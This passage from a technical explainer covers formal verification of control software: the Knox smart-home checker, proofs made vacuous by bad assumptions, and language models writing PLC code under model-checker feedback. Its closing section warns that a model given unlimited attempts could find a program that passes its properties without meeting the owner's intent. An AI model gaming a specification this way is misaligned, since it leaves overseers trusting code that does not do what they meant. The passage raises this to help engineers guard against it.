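Knox, the checker that Menezes and colleagues built, handles any number of routines. It checks every *cut*, a combination of points that the routines may have reached. If no routine has set a device, or if routines have set it differently, Knox uses the state that is worst for the clause, so it doesn't need to try every order in which the commands could run. Three routines of three commands have 1,680 possible orders but only 64 cuts. Seven routines of seven commands have about 7 × 10³⁶ orders and about 2.1 million cuts.

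On 500 routines, Knox took about a quarter of a second and TapChecker about 69 seconds. To compare accuracy, the researchers extended TapChecker to check groups of three routines and added safety clauses that only two or three routines running together could break. The extended TapChecker missed 3.44 percent of the conflicts with one three-way clause and 12.2 percent with four, while Knox missed none. The researchers wrote these clauses to expose this weakness, so the percentages don't show how many conflicts TapChecker would miss in ordinary homes.

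Knox's worst-case assumption also produces false alarms. These made up less than 4 percent of its warnings in tests with two or three routines of two or three commands each, the only sizes for which the paper reports this rate. A warning counted as correct if the conflict could occur from any starting state, even one that a given home never enters. By this standard, the 8 pm routine breaks the clause on its own, because it turns on the camera two commands before the porch light. Few residents would want a warning about a moment of darkness, though they could prevent the warning by reordering the commands.

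The proof that Knox misses nothing assumes a home where devices never fail and only commands change their states. In the SHACR tests, a camera lost power when a rule switched off its smart plug. Knox would therefore miss this problem unless somebody wrote a clause linking the camera to the plug. Its language also can't express time, so a clause can't allow a door to stay open for five minutes.

Safety clauses can also conflict with each other, and a tool that enforces them may then make matters worse. Menezes and colleagues give an example for an older system, APEX, which makes a command's preconditions true before carrying it out. Suppose the air conditioning needs a closed window and cleaning with bleach needs an open one. If someone turns on the air conditioning during the cleaning, APEX closes the window and traps the fumes. Knox first checks whether any state of the home satisfies every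 clause, and these two pass because the resident could leave the air conditioning off. Neither system decides whether cooling or fresh air takes priority.

### Proofs that cover less than they seem to

A proof covers only the properties that somebody stated. The tower's three properties don't cover how often the pump starts or what happens when its motor overheats, so a controller could satisfy all of them and still wear out the pump. As with STPA, somebody has to think of the fire reserve before it can be checked.

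A property can also hold because its condition never arises, which logicians call *vacuous truth*. Suppose a mistake in the model makes power cheap all day. The original rules then keep the tower full, and the priority property holds because the reserve and the bill never conflict. In fact it would hold for any controller, even one that never ran the pump. An engineer can detect this by checking

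EF (volume ≤ 360 ∧ expensive)

which means that the conflict occurs in some reachable state. If it doesn't, the proof of the priority is worthless. Chan and colleagues ran a similar check on the TCAS model, to make sure that their altimeter reading could always become valid or invalid again.

Assumptions about the surroundings can cause subtler errors. Every proof needs some, because no car can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of it. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) examines how such assumptions can go wrong in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Engineers write each assumption as a test, and the proof leaves out any sequence of events that fails it.

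One kind of modelling error is to make the surroundings adapt to the controller. For example, a car that never brakes can pass verification if the model always moves obstacles out of its way. The tower's model would have the same error if it assumed that the town "never draws water below the reserve". An engineer might write that as a reasonable request to the town, but in the model it would make households stop using water at 300 m³, so every controller would pass.

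A proof can also make a faulty controller look safe if its assumptions remove every situation in which the controller has to act. This happens, for example, if a model allows a car only to brake. Suppose the tower's model limits expensive power to 11 hours at a time. The tower then holds 340 m³ when cheap power returns at 17:00, so the original rules pass. The proof is correct for that tariff, but the town's expensive period lasts 16 hours.

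Selvaraj and colleagues propose conditions on the assumptions and on the *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every pass through the controller's loop and implies the safety requirement. For the tower with a start level of 360, "the volume is at least 300" is a loop invariant. The researchers prove that if these conditions hold, neither error can make a faulty controller provably safe. The conditions worked as intended on a faulty and a correct version of a safety controller for automated driving.

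This protects against two mistakes, but a model can be wrong in other ways, for instance by leaving out error in the tower's gauge. Engineers can include that error and raise the start level to match if they know roughly how large the error may be.

### When a language model writes the code

In 2024, Mohamad Fakih and colleagues published LLM4PLC, a system in which a large language model writes a control program for a PLC and then revises it in response to errors from a compiler and a model checker. This raised the share of successful programs from 47 to 72 percent and experts' ratings of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. The language models were much weaker than current ones, so the gain from feedback is more informative than the final percentage.

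In a larger 2025 test by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, models had to write code from formal specifications and prove that the code met them. Success rates were 82 percent in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. These were general programming tasks, so the rates may not carry over to controllers for pumps and access doors. The rates also measure only whether the code met the specification provided.

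A program can compile and pass its check but still not do what its owner meant. For example, if a language model wrote the tower's original two rules without error, and also wrote the property "the tower never runs dry", the program would pass. The risk is greatest when one model writes both the program and the property from the same description, because anything missing from the description is likely to be missing from both.

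The division of work at GSI offers some protection, because the people who wrote the requirements knew the accelerator and didn't write the program. A town could do the same by having the fire service and water engineers write the properties and a language model write the rules. The checker could reject any version that lets the volume fall below 300 m³, and the model could try again. Someone would still have to read the properties carefully, because a model with unlimited attempts could eventually find a program that satisfies them but never turns the pump off.
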